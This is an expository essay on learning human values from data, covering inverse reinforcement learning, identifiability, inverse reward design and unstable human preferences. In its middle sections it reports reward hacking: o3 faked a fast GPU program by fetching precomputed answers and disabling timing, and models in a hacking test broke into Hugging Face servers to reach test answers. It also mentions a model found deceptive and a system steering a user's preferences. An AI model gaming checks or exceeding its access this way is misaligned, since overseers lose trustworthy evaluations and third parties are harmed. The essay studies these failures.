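# Learning human values from data: identifiability and uncertainty

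## The inference problem and the terms it uses

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person values from evidence, so that a machine can act on those values. The evidence may be the person's actions, their comparisons between two options, or their corrections. Researchers call any method of this kind reward learning. Alternatively, a programmer can write the values down as a formula, but such formulas often reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

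In the oldest version of the problem, the learner, meaning the system that does the inferring, works from behaviour alone. Suppose a person walks to the shop, takes a direct train although a route with a change would be slightly faster, and picks a thriller in the evening. The learner must work out what the person was after from a record that contains situations, actions and what happened next, but no values. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces the word "inverse" in the problem's name to this omission. Kang also lists people who already face the problem: a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to know how doctors weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer who records expert drivers. Identifiability is the question of whether the inference has a definite answer, even when the learner's record never ends.

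### Home and shop

In a small example, a person can be in one of two states, at home or at the shop. A state describes everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In each state, the person can take one of two actions, staying for another hour or walking to the other place. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. Here, walking always gets the person to the other place. If they took an unreliable bus from home instead, they might still be at home one time in ten.

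A reward function gives a number to each step, where a step consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. It is the formal stand-in for what the person values. Suppose that the person needs groceries, likes a quiet hour at home and is indifferent to everything else:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 |
| Walk from home to the shop | 3 |
| Stay at the shop | 0 |
| Walk from the shop to home | 0 |

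A policy is a rule that gives the action the person takes in each state, or the probability of each action. "Always stay" and "always walk" are both policies.

To compare policies one has to add up rewards over time, and later rewards usually count for less. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the factor by which a reward loses weight with every step of delay. The return is the discounted total:

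return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

This example uses γ = 0.5, which discounts future rewards far more steeply than a real person would but keeps the sums short. Starting from home, "always stay" has a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. "Always walk" has a return of 3 + 0 + 0.75 + 0 + … = 4, and no other policy does better, so it is the optimal policy. When chance plays a part, the expected return replaces the return. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the same definitions. The states, actions, transition function, starting probabilities, reward function and discount rate together make up a Markov decision process.

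Now let a learner plan the person's day, and let it have inferred, wrongly, that the person cares only about quiet hours at home. It arranges for the person to stay in. Under the person's real reward function this plan has a return of 2 where 4 was possible. The difference, 2, is the regret:

regret = (expected return of the best policy for the true reward function) − (expected return of the best policy for the inferred one)

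Both returns use the true reward function. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, score inferred reward functions this way, and call this measure the weakest of theirs because it requires only the right choice of action. A learner that put the trip to the shop at 30 instead of 3 would have a badly wrong reward function but zero regret, since "always walk" would still be best. Their stronger measures compare the reward values directly.

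### From behaviour back to values

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a policy. Skalse and Abate state the IRL problem roughly as follows. A learner observes a policy that was derived in some way from an unknown reward function R. The learner may or may not know the environment's transition function and discount rate. It has to produce a reward function as close as possible to R, where the intended use determines what counts as close.

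To infer a person's values from their behaviour, the learner also needs an assumption about how values produce behaviour. For example, a person who stays at home all day may love the quiet, or may have forgotten that the fridge is empty. The person's decision rule is how their values actually turn into choices, including the effects of haste, habit and bias. The behavioural model is what the learner assumes that rule to be. The full IRL problem is therefore to find the reward function, given a policy and a behavioural model.

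Skalse and Abate count three behavioural models as standard. The simplest takes the person to be optimal, which people plainly are not, since they make mistakes and have limited information. The second is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur:

probability of action a in state s = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For the person at home, Q is 4 for walking and 3 for staying. The person walks in about 73 per cent of the hours that begin at home if β = 1, about 95 per cent if β = 3, and about half if β = 0.

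The third model, causal entropy maximisation, adds a bonus to the return for keeping one's choices random. Skalse and Abate defend this seemingly odd description of human behaviour with the train example. A traveller with limited attention may prefer the direct train because missing a connection on the faster route would delay them. The bonus roughly captures this preference for plans that still work when one makes mistakes.

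How accurate the result needs to be depends on its use. If an engineer only wants a robot to copy a demonstration, any reward function that produces the right movements will do, whether or not the demonstrator had it in mind. A system meant to serve the person needs the person's actual aims. Skalse and Abate address this second use, where most of the difficulties arise.

### Where the problem came from

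Economists faced the problem first. Their theory of demand assumed that consumers maximise utility, which nobody could measure with much certainty. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed working backwards and defining utility through what people buy, an approach economists call revealed preference. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem in control engineering when he asked which objective a given controller could be optimal for.

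People's choices are not perfectly consistent, so a model in which everyone always picks the best option cannot fit them. In 1973, Daniel McFadden addressed this by assuming that the value of each option has a part the observer can model and a random part that only the chooser sees. Choices then look random to the observer even though the chooser is maximising value. In 1987, John Rust extended the idea to sequences of choices in which today's action affects tomorrow's options, which led to the field called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists want to use these models to make predictions about policies that no one has tried. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over time, so past data contain almost no direct evidence about a lower tax. Economists estimated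 the preferences of Danish car owners and used them to compute how the owners would behave under other rates.

In machine learning, the question goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits that abstract with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They used the term "degeneracy" for the existence of a large set of reward functions that make the observed policy optimal. To choose among these, they proposed a heuristic that prefers a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. They aimed to understand how people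 and animals learn and to give artificial agents an objective.

The second use has since grown large. Rawat and Rust report that engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps, to learn how travellers trade time against distance, hills, safety and scenery. To their knowledge, it is the largest published application of IRL. The two traditions also share their mathematics. Kang proves that the economists' model, with the usual assumption about the random part, gives the same choice probabilities as the causal-entropy model. A finding about identifiability in one field therefore generally applies to the other.

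### When an inverse problem has a definite answer

Mathematicians have a standard test for such problems. In 1902 Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and the solution changes continuously with the data, so that a small change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Each condition has a counterpart in the problem of learning human values from data.

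Existence here means that people have values of the kind a learner looks for. Mathematically, this condition is easy to meet. Under the optimality model some reward function always fits, because one that gives zero to every step makes every policy optimal. But the fitted function may not correspond to anything in the person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe someone who samples several genres of film before finding out that they like thrillers most. Their model assumes that the preference for thrillers was there from the start and that the viewer gradually discovers it. But the viewing could instead have created the preference, in which case there was no fixed reward function for the learner to find at the start.

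A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one candidate, and partially identifiable if such data would narrow the candidates to a set. This set, called the ambiguity set, contains all the reward functions that fit the data equally well. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) describes how recent work obtains a unique answer by redefining the solution as the entire set of reward functions under which no action would improve on the observed policy. That set is unique by definition, but a learner that has to act still has many candidate reward functions, and the best action may differ between them.

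In value learning, Hadamard's last condition requires that small errors in the data or the behavioural model cause only small errors in the inferred values. The learner can be slightly wrong about what the person did, and it will almost certainly be wrong about the decision rule. Misspecification is a mismatch between the behavioural model and the real decision rule. Skalse and Abate regard some misspecification as unavoidable, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Misspecification is manageable if a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward function, but it may make the method unworkable if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred values.

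### Uncertainty that shrinks and uncertainty that stays

The IRL problem, as stated, assumes that the learner knows the person's policy. In practice, the learner has to estimate the policy from a finite record of behavior. If the person, when at home, walks to the shop with probability 0.73, the learner's estimate will typically be off by about four percentage points after 100 observed hours, and by less than half a point after 10,000. This error is called sampling uncertainty, and it shrinks toward zero as the learner observes more.

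A second reward function predicts the same behaviour as the one in the table. Under this one, the person has no interest in groceries and simply likes to walk. Every walk is worth 2 and every hour spent in one place is worth 1, whether at home or at the shop. This gives Q = 4 for walking and Q = 3 for staying in both states. Under the original reward function, the values are also 4 and 3 at home, but 2 and 1 at the shop. Under Boltzmann rationality only the gap between the actions matters, and the gap is always 1, so both people walk in 73 per cent of hours from either place. A learner deciding whether to have groceries delivered needs to know which reward function the person has, but more observations of the same kind cannot reveal it.

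Econometricians have long separated problems of identification from problems of statistics. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that the observer has unlimited data and asking what would remain unknown. Whatever would remain unknown is a problem of identification, while uncertainty that unlimited data would remove is a problem of statistics. The paper gives the example of missing data, where a larger sample brings more unrecorded outcomes as well as more recorded ones. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) states that sampling uncertainty falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, while the degree of partial identification stays constant.

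Many learners express their uncertainty as probabilities. The prior is the probability the learner assigns to each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour, and the posterior is the probability it assigns to each afterwards. To calculate the posterior, the learner multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability of the observed behaviour under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) brought this approach to IRL.

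Suppose that the learner starts with three candidates: the grocery shopper, the walker and the lover of quiet hours at home, who by the same formula would stay in for about 82 per cent of the hours that begin there. A few dozen observations are normally enough to make the third very improbable, but they don't change the relative probability of the other two, which assign the same probability to everything the learner sees. If the grocery shopper starts out four times as probable as the walker, it will still be four times as probable after ten years. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes the general pattern, in which data locate the region that contains the answer and the prior alone determines how probability is spread within it.

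## Why values are learned instead of written by hand

A programmer could avoid the inference problem by writing the reward function by hand. This works for some tasks, such as chess, where a program needs little more than a reward for winning because the rules limit what else can happen. For other tasks, a handwritten reward function usually omits things its author did not think of, and a system that searches hard for the highest reward tends to exploit those omissions.

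### What a written reward function omits

Suppose a programmer writes a reward function for the person in the home-and-shop example: 3 for each shopping trip from home, 1 for each quiet hour at home and 0 for everything else. As long as the person can only stay or walk, this function is correct. Then a taxi firm opens, and its cars make the round trip within the hour, so the person could go shopping every hour instead of every second hour. Under the written function, "always take the taxi" has a return of 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, against 4 for "always walk". But the fare costs the person 5 in the same units, so a taxi trip is worth −2, and the true return of the taxi policy is −4. The regret rises from 0 to 8 although the formula hasn't changed. The programmer left out money because none of the original actions cost any.

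OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known real case. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the boat settled in a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average.

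DeepMind (2020) classifies the points for targets as a shaping reward, an interim reward that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is optimal, and in this case they made circling the best policy for the reward the agent received. Better training would therefore not have sent the boat back to the course.

By 2025, language models were exploiting the programs that check their work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of o3, an OpenAI model, on programming and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code compared the program's output with a known correct answer and measured how long it took. o3 submitted a program that found the answer the scoring code had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. The program therefore gave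 the correct result and seemed to run almost instantly.

o3 did something of this kind in 0.7 per cent of runs on one collection of tasks. On another, where it could read the whole scoring function, the rate was more than 43 times as high, and on one task it cheated in every run. METR gave o3 no reward for its test scores. It therefore treats the cheating as a habit from training, where high scores did bring reward.

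The boat agent had no general knowledge of races or of what people wanted from the game, but o3 did have this kind of knowledge. METR asked it ten times whether the graphics-processor plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. This limits what value learning can achieve by itself, because a model can represent human intentions accurately and still do whatever its training rewarded. What it learns about people's values must also shape the objective it pursues.

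### Russell's argument against fixed objectives

Stuart Russell has long argued that the problem is general. He calls the usual approach to AI the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes his view that nobody can include every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function and weight them all correctly, or even know what the right ones are. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell concludes that the standard model will become "progressively untenable" in real-world applications.

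Russell returned to the argument in October 2026, the week after OpenAI abandoned the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Tests had found the model deceptive and misaligned in other ways, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, which quotes Russell's reaction: "I think it's about time." According to a Ukrainian summary of his remarks, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said that he had first used the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014 and now regretted it. He said people take the solution to be a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.

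InternetUA also reports Russell's explanation of why the standard model worked for so long. A laboratory robot that can only drive around the building can safely follow an order to go to the lift or greet a visitor, because a person can foresee most of what it might do. Problems arise when a machine has many more options and its actions have serious consequences. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

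So the argument is weak for narrow tasks and gets stronger as a machine has more options. It also applies to learned reward functions, because evidence about a person is incomplete too, and a machine that treated its inferred reward function as final would again be optimizing a fixed objective, as in the standard model. Russell therefore proposes that the machine remain uncertain about the objective, which he expects to make it more likely to defer to people.

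### Treating the written reward as evidence

A written reward function still contains a lot of information about what its author wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to use that information without taking the function literally. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot later meets lava, which her function does not cover.

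In inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward function Alice wrote for a particular training environment as evidence about her true reward function. The central assumption is that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in that environment, as judged by their true reward function.

The method describes each route by its features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells, and a reward function is a list of weights, one per feature. Let w be a candidate for Alice's true weights and v the weights she wrote. Let φ(v) be the average feature counts of the robot's routes when it follows v in the training environment. Then

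probability that Alice writes v, if her true weights are w = exp(β·w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Here w·φ(v) is the true value of the behaviour that v produces, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β·w·φ(v′)) over every function v′ that she could have written. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, applied to the choice of a reward function instead of an action. Bayes' rule turns it around:

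posterior probability of w ∝ prior probability of w × exp(β·w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

For example, suppose each step lowers the reward by 1, and Alice can write either "avoid grass" or "ignore grass". In the training environment, "avoid grass" leads to a 10-step route on dirt, and "ignore grass" leads to an 8-step route with four cells of grass. If Alice minds grass, and each cell of it lowers her reward by another 2, the routes are worth −10 and −16 to her, and with β = 1 she writes "avoid grass" more than 99 per cent of the time. If she does not mind grass, the routes are worth −10 and −8, and she writes "avoid grass" only about 12 per cent of the time. On reading "avoid grass", the robot should therefore multiply the odds that she minds grass by about eight.

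The calculation gives no information about the lava weight, because no route in the training environment crosses lava and the weight is always multiplied by zero. Only the prior distinguishes between candidates that differ just in that weight, as it did between the grocery shopper and the walker. The robot is therefore most uncertain about things that were absent when Alice designed the reward.

The robot then has to use this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally probable, and must choose between a 10-step route across one cell of lava and a 14-step detour on dirt. The average lava weight is 0, so the expected rewards are −10 and −14, and a robot that maximises expected reward drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning with the expected reward is always equivalent to planning with the average weights, which discards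 the uncertainty. They instead have the robot judge each route by the lowest reward that any candidate reward function gives it. The lava route then scores −20 and the detour still scores −14, so the robot takes the detour.

Worst-case planning has a technical difficulty because it depends on where each reward function has its zero. If an action has zero for every feature, all the candidate reward functions give it the same value, so the robot will choose it unless another action is better under every candidate. Measuring rewards against a common reference point fixes this. Average behaviour in the training environment worked best as the reference in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps.

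Computing Z(w) exactly is also impractical, because it requires solving a separate planning problem for every reward function Alice might have written. One approximation uses a sample of these functions. Another computes how the robot would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and runs ordinary IRL on them. A higher β corresponds to more trust in Alice as a designer.

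### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. They counted the runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared inverse reward design with a robot that maximised the written reward literally. There were four versions of the task:

| Version | What the robot could sense | Result |
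|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Each terrain type directly, lava included | Inverse reward design avoided lava reliably |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training; on the test map, lava looks like the target to one and like grass to the other | It preferred the target on which both sensors agreed |
| Raw observations | Fifty numerical features, with no indicator for lava | Nearly as good as in the simpler versions |
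| Classifier | The output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target | Much harder for both robots |

The version with raw observations is the most informative because the robot avoided lava even though neither it nor the designer had a concept of lava. Lava produced unfamiliar features, and many reward functions that fitted Alice's intentions on the training map assigned different values to those features. The classifier removed much of this signal by sorting every cell into one of the three known types before the robot evaluated it. There was a fair chance that the classifier would label at least one lava cell as the target.

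The experiment shows that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but it involved no human designers. The researchers drew the written reward at random in the two simpler versions and set it themselves in the other two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their reward functions were linear, and that the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a good approximation of the true reward function. They acknowledge that they modelled designers' mistakes as random, whereas real designers may make systematic ones, and that a worst-case planner avoids good things that are unfamiliar, such as a pot of gold. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the robot must know which reward functions the designer was choosing among. A language model's developers would find it hard to write such a list.

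### Learned rewards can fail in the same way

Learning a reward function avoids the need to list everything that matters, but an optimiser can still exploit errors in the learned function. In its discussion of the boat race, OpenAI suggested demonstrations, human feedback and experience from similar games as remedies, but warned that these might have shortcomings of their own. For example, an agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might infer that leaving the road is never serious. A neural network that predicts rewards might also assign high reward to situations that don't match any reasonable goal.

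The usual check on a learned reward function is its average error on data like its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low average error does not guarantee low regret, because optimisation favours whatever has the highest learned reward, which may be something the training data hardly covers.

Suppose a learner picks one of 1,000 plans for a person's evening, and each plan makes up one thousandth of its training data. The best plan is worth 1. The learned function is right about 999 plans, but it gives 1.1 to a plan that is worth 0. Its average error is 1.1/1,000, or about 0.001, which would look excellent in a test of average error. But the learner chooses the bad plan, so the regret is 1, the full value of the best plan.

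Fluri and colleagues also prove that if the training data covers every possible step, a sufficiently small average error guarantees low regret. In the example, an average error below 0.0001 would keep the regret below 0.1, because the errors on the chosen plan and the best plan could not add up to more than 0.1. But the required accuracy depends on how rare the rarest step is. With a million equally common plans, the average error would have to be a thousand times smaller for the same guarantee.

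A better choice of data cannot always solve the problem either. If there are 1,000 bad plans with no steps in common, at least one of them makes up at most a thousandth of the data, however the data is chosen. A learned function can overrate that plan with little increase in its average error. The theorem establishes that such a function exists, but not how often training produces one. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures remain possible when the optimiser is penalised for departing from a reference policy, a common safeguard in training language models.

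This failure is called over-optimisation. A weak optimiser that compares three plans will rarely find the overrated one, while one that searches all 1,000 will always choose it. The same thing happens in the taxi example, although the error there came from a programmer's omission rather than from too little data.

Replacing the reward function with a judge that reads each answer does not remove the danger. METR expects systems trained this way to learn to convince the judge instead of doing what the user wanted. Penalising the cheating that a judge detects may teach a model to cheat in ways that the judge misses.

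### What imitation gives up

If every reward function can be exploited, one might instead train a machine to copy what people do. Almost everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race, so a machine that copies them would too. It also wouldn't have to distinguish the grocery shopper from the walker, since it needs only their behaviour.

Imitation falls short when the machine has to do something that people have not already shown it. A machine that imitates the grocery shopper has no basis for deciding whether a delivery service would be better. It would also copy the shopper's mistakes, such as staying home because they forgot the fridge was empty.

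In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse argues that imitation keeps a system close to human performance. A chess program trained on the games of strong players might become slightly better than any of them by combining their best moves. To invent new strategies and play far better than humans, it needs something like a reward to maximise. Skalse wrote that language models were mainly automating things people already knew how to do, and expected reward optimisation to become important again once developers wanted models to do more than that. That has since happened. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes reasoning models that carry out research projects and are beginning to advance science, and their training includes reinforcement learning towards goals.

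### Written principles with learned interpretation

Developers of language models now combine written values with learned ones. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes two main current methods of alignment training. One is part of reinforcement learning. A grader, usually another AI model, checks whether the actions of the model being trained are consistent with a spec, a constitution or a preference model, and the training rewards them accordingly. A spec or constitution is a document that describes in ordinary language how the model should behave. A preference model is learned, typically from people's comparisons between answers. Developers use these graders alongside automatic checks, such as tests that a program must pass.

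The other method relies on what a model has already absorbed from human text. Developers may add texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards the part of its training data that reflects such behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that ordinary writing about AI systems made models less aligned when they were told they were AI assistants, while extra text portraying AI positively made them more aligned. The improvement persisted through later training.

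A constitution is written by hand, so it can have gaps like any other written objective. But a grader has to turn an instruction such as "be honest" into scores for actions, and its understanding of honesty comes from human text and human judgements. This gives the document an advantage over a formula. Alice's reward function gave lava no weight because she had not mentioned it, whereas a grader that has read about lava can penalise it without an instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their method to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are. A grader may make similar inferences about what a constitution's writers meant, but it does so through learned habits of reading, without explicitly calculating which other meanings remain possible.

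These habits can fail in unfamiliar situations. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and accessed the test answers. Pachocki points out that the models respected one boundary by not trying to manipulate people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. He concludes that grading against a document works well on average, but depends heavily on which situations the training covered. Relying on human text has a different weakness. Under enough pressure to achieve hard objectives, a model whose reasoning seems aligned can learn to distort that reasoning until it permits whatever achieves the goal.

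## Whether people have values of the form a learner looks for

Any behaviour has some reward function that fits it, so a good fit cannot show that human values meet Hadamard's first condition, that a solution exists. A better test is whether people's preferences have the structure a reward function requires.

### What a utility function requires

A utility function gives each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected number. A reward function is a special case, in which the utility of a sequence of steps is the sum of their rewards. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over outcomes, and over lotteries between outcomes, have a utility function if they satisfy four axioms. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list them:

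- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: preferences vary continuously with the probabilities in a lottery, without sudden jumps.
- Independence: a preference for A over B stays the same if both options carry the same fixed chance of getting C instead.

Suppose a person prefers a thriller to a documentary, and a documentary to ironing. Give the thriller a utility of 1 and ironing a utility of 0. By continuity, some lottery between the thriller and ironing is exactly as good as the documentary. If that lottery gives the thriller a probability of 0.7, the documentary has a utility of 0.7. Starting with 120 for the thriller and 20 for ironing would have put the documentary at 90. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.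 If U is one utility function for this person, all the others have the form

U′ = aU + b, with a > 0

This freedom causes no problem for a learner, since every version of the scale leads to the same choices. But it means the axioms give no way to compare one person's units with another's.

Completeness is the most disputed axiom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, adding a small bonus such as a free flight to one of them would make the person prefer it, but someone with a gap in their preferences would remain undecided.

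Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that rationality does not require complete preferences, so a learner need not treat such gaps as mistakes to correct. The usual argument for treating them as mistakes is that a trader can exploit anyone who breaks the axioms. For example, the would-be emigrant could give up "emigrate with a free flight" for "stay", since neither is better, and then give up "stay" for "emigrate without the flight", which is worse than what they started with. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down.

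A reward function requires more than the four axioms. Because it scores each step separately, it cannot represent the value of keeping a promise unless the state records that the person made one. A utility function over whole histories avoids this limit but may fit behavior too easily. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, one utility function explains the purchases by a taste for apples. Another assigns 1 to that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. Both fit perfectly, but the second is useless for predicting anything else.

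### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists have found that people's preferences can change depending on how they are asked. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had people choose between two bets and also price each one separately. One bet in each pair had the higher chance of winning, and the other had the larger prize. People often chose the bet with the higher chance of winning but put a higher price on the other.

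Lichtenstein's interview with one student gives the numbers for such a case:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | The student's three bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 | 500, 650, 550 |
| B | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 | 400, 400, 400 |

The two bets have almost the same average payoff, about 385 and 386 points. The student bid more for A every time, yet chose B over A all three times. No single utility function can give both results, and adding random mistakes to one would not easily explain why the student was so consistent.

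Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. A choice has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. They do not insist on calling this irrational. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) describes a broader view from two decades of such research, that people often construct their preferences while answering. He asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures put the same options in a different order. More data may not help a learner with this problem, because one trained only on choices will become increasingly certain that the student prefers B, while one trained only on prices will become increasingly certain of the opposite.

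*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether an arbitrary number affects how much people will pay for a product. Fifty-five business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, against $16 for those in the bottom fifth. For the better of two wines, the averages were $38 and $12. But more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the other.

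Unfamiliarity with the products cannot fully explain this effect, because it also appeared when people had already experienced what they were pricing. In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second tone and then considered a hypothetical payment for hearing it again. Those who had considered 50 cents later demanded about 60 cents on average to hear such tones, while those who had considered 10 cents demanded about 40 cents.

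Ariely and colleagues propose that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for a better one. If they happen to accept the ordinary wine at $25, they will price the better one above $25 to stay consistent. Their later choices can therefore satisfy transitivity even though chance set the price level. A learner that took this consistency as proof of an underlying utility function would be wrong.

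The size of the effect is disputed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the study in a laboratory with similar products. The correlations between the random number and the stated selling price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. When they asked for buying prices instead, students with the highest random numbers offered slightly less for the keyboard than those with the lowest. They found no effect on the prices of lotteries. They acknowledge that the move from a classroom to a laboratory may explain the difference. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that the results of another reported failure to replicate were consistent with the original. Caution is therefore warranted about the original numbers, but the evidence from preference reversals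 does not depend on them.

Even if people's rankings are stable, a learner often needs to know how much more they value one outcome than another. In the home-and-shop example, "always walk" was the best policy because a trip to the shop was worth 3. If the trip were worth only 1.2, the person would still rank it above a quiet hour, but staying at home would be better than "always walk", with a return of 2 rather than 1.6.

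### Values that change, or that the learner changes

A person's preferences can also be clear at every moment but change over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Learning both preferences perfectly may still leave it unclear which one the assistant should follow.

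To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The learner's actions can change this state. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but after they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and is ahead from the third. The best policy by this measure is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he did not want that at the start.

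Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under all the reward functions the person could come to have. They compare eight objectives that a system could pursue in such situations, and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Judge each moment by the person's preferences at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Judge everything by their final preferences | Ignores their earlier objections to being changed |
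| Judge everything by their initial preferences | Can lock in preferences they would have outgrown |
| Use the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on that course |
| Allow only plans that leave this natural course unchanged | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Look only one step ahead | Limits ability, and can still favour clickbait |
| Use one reward function that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which one is correct |
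| Allow only plans that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as inaction | Sometimes only inaction qualifies |

Acting on a person's initial preferences can even turn the person away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he is.

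The mathematics alone may not show which changes in preferences are acceptable. Suppose Bob initially dislikes opera, and a music teacher takes him to performances until he loves it. The ratings could be identical to those in the conspiracy example, yet many people would approve of the teacher. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive notion of optimal behaviour exists here, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

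### Approximation, reasons and doubt about the form itself

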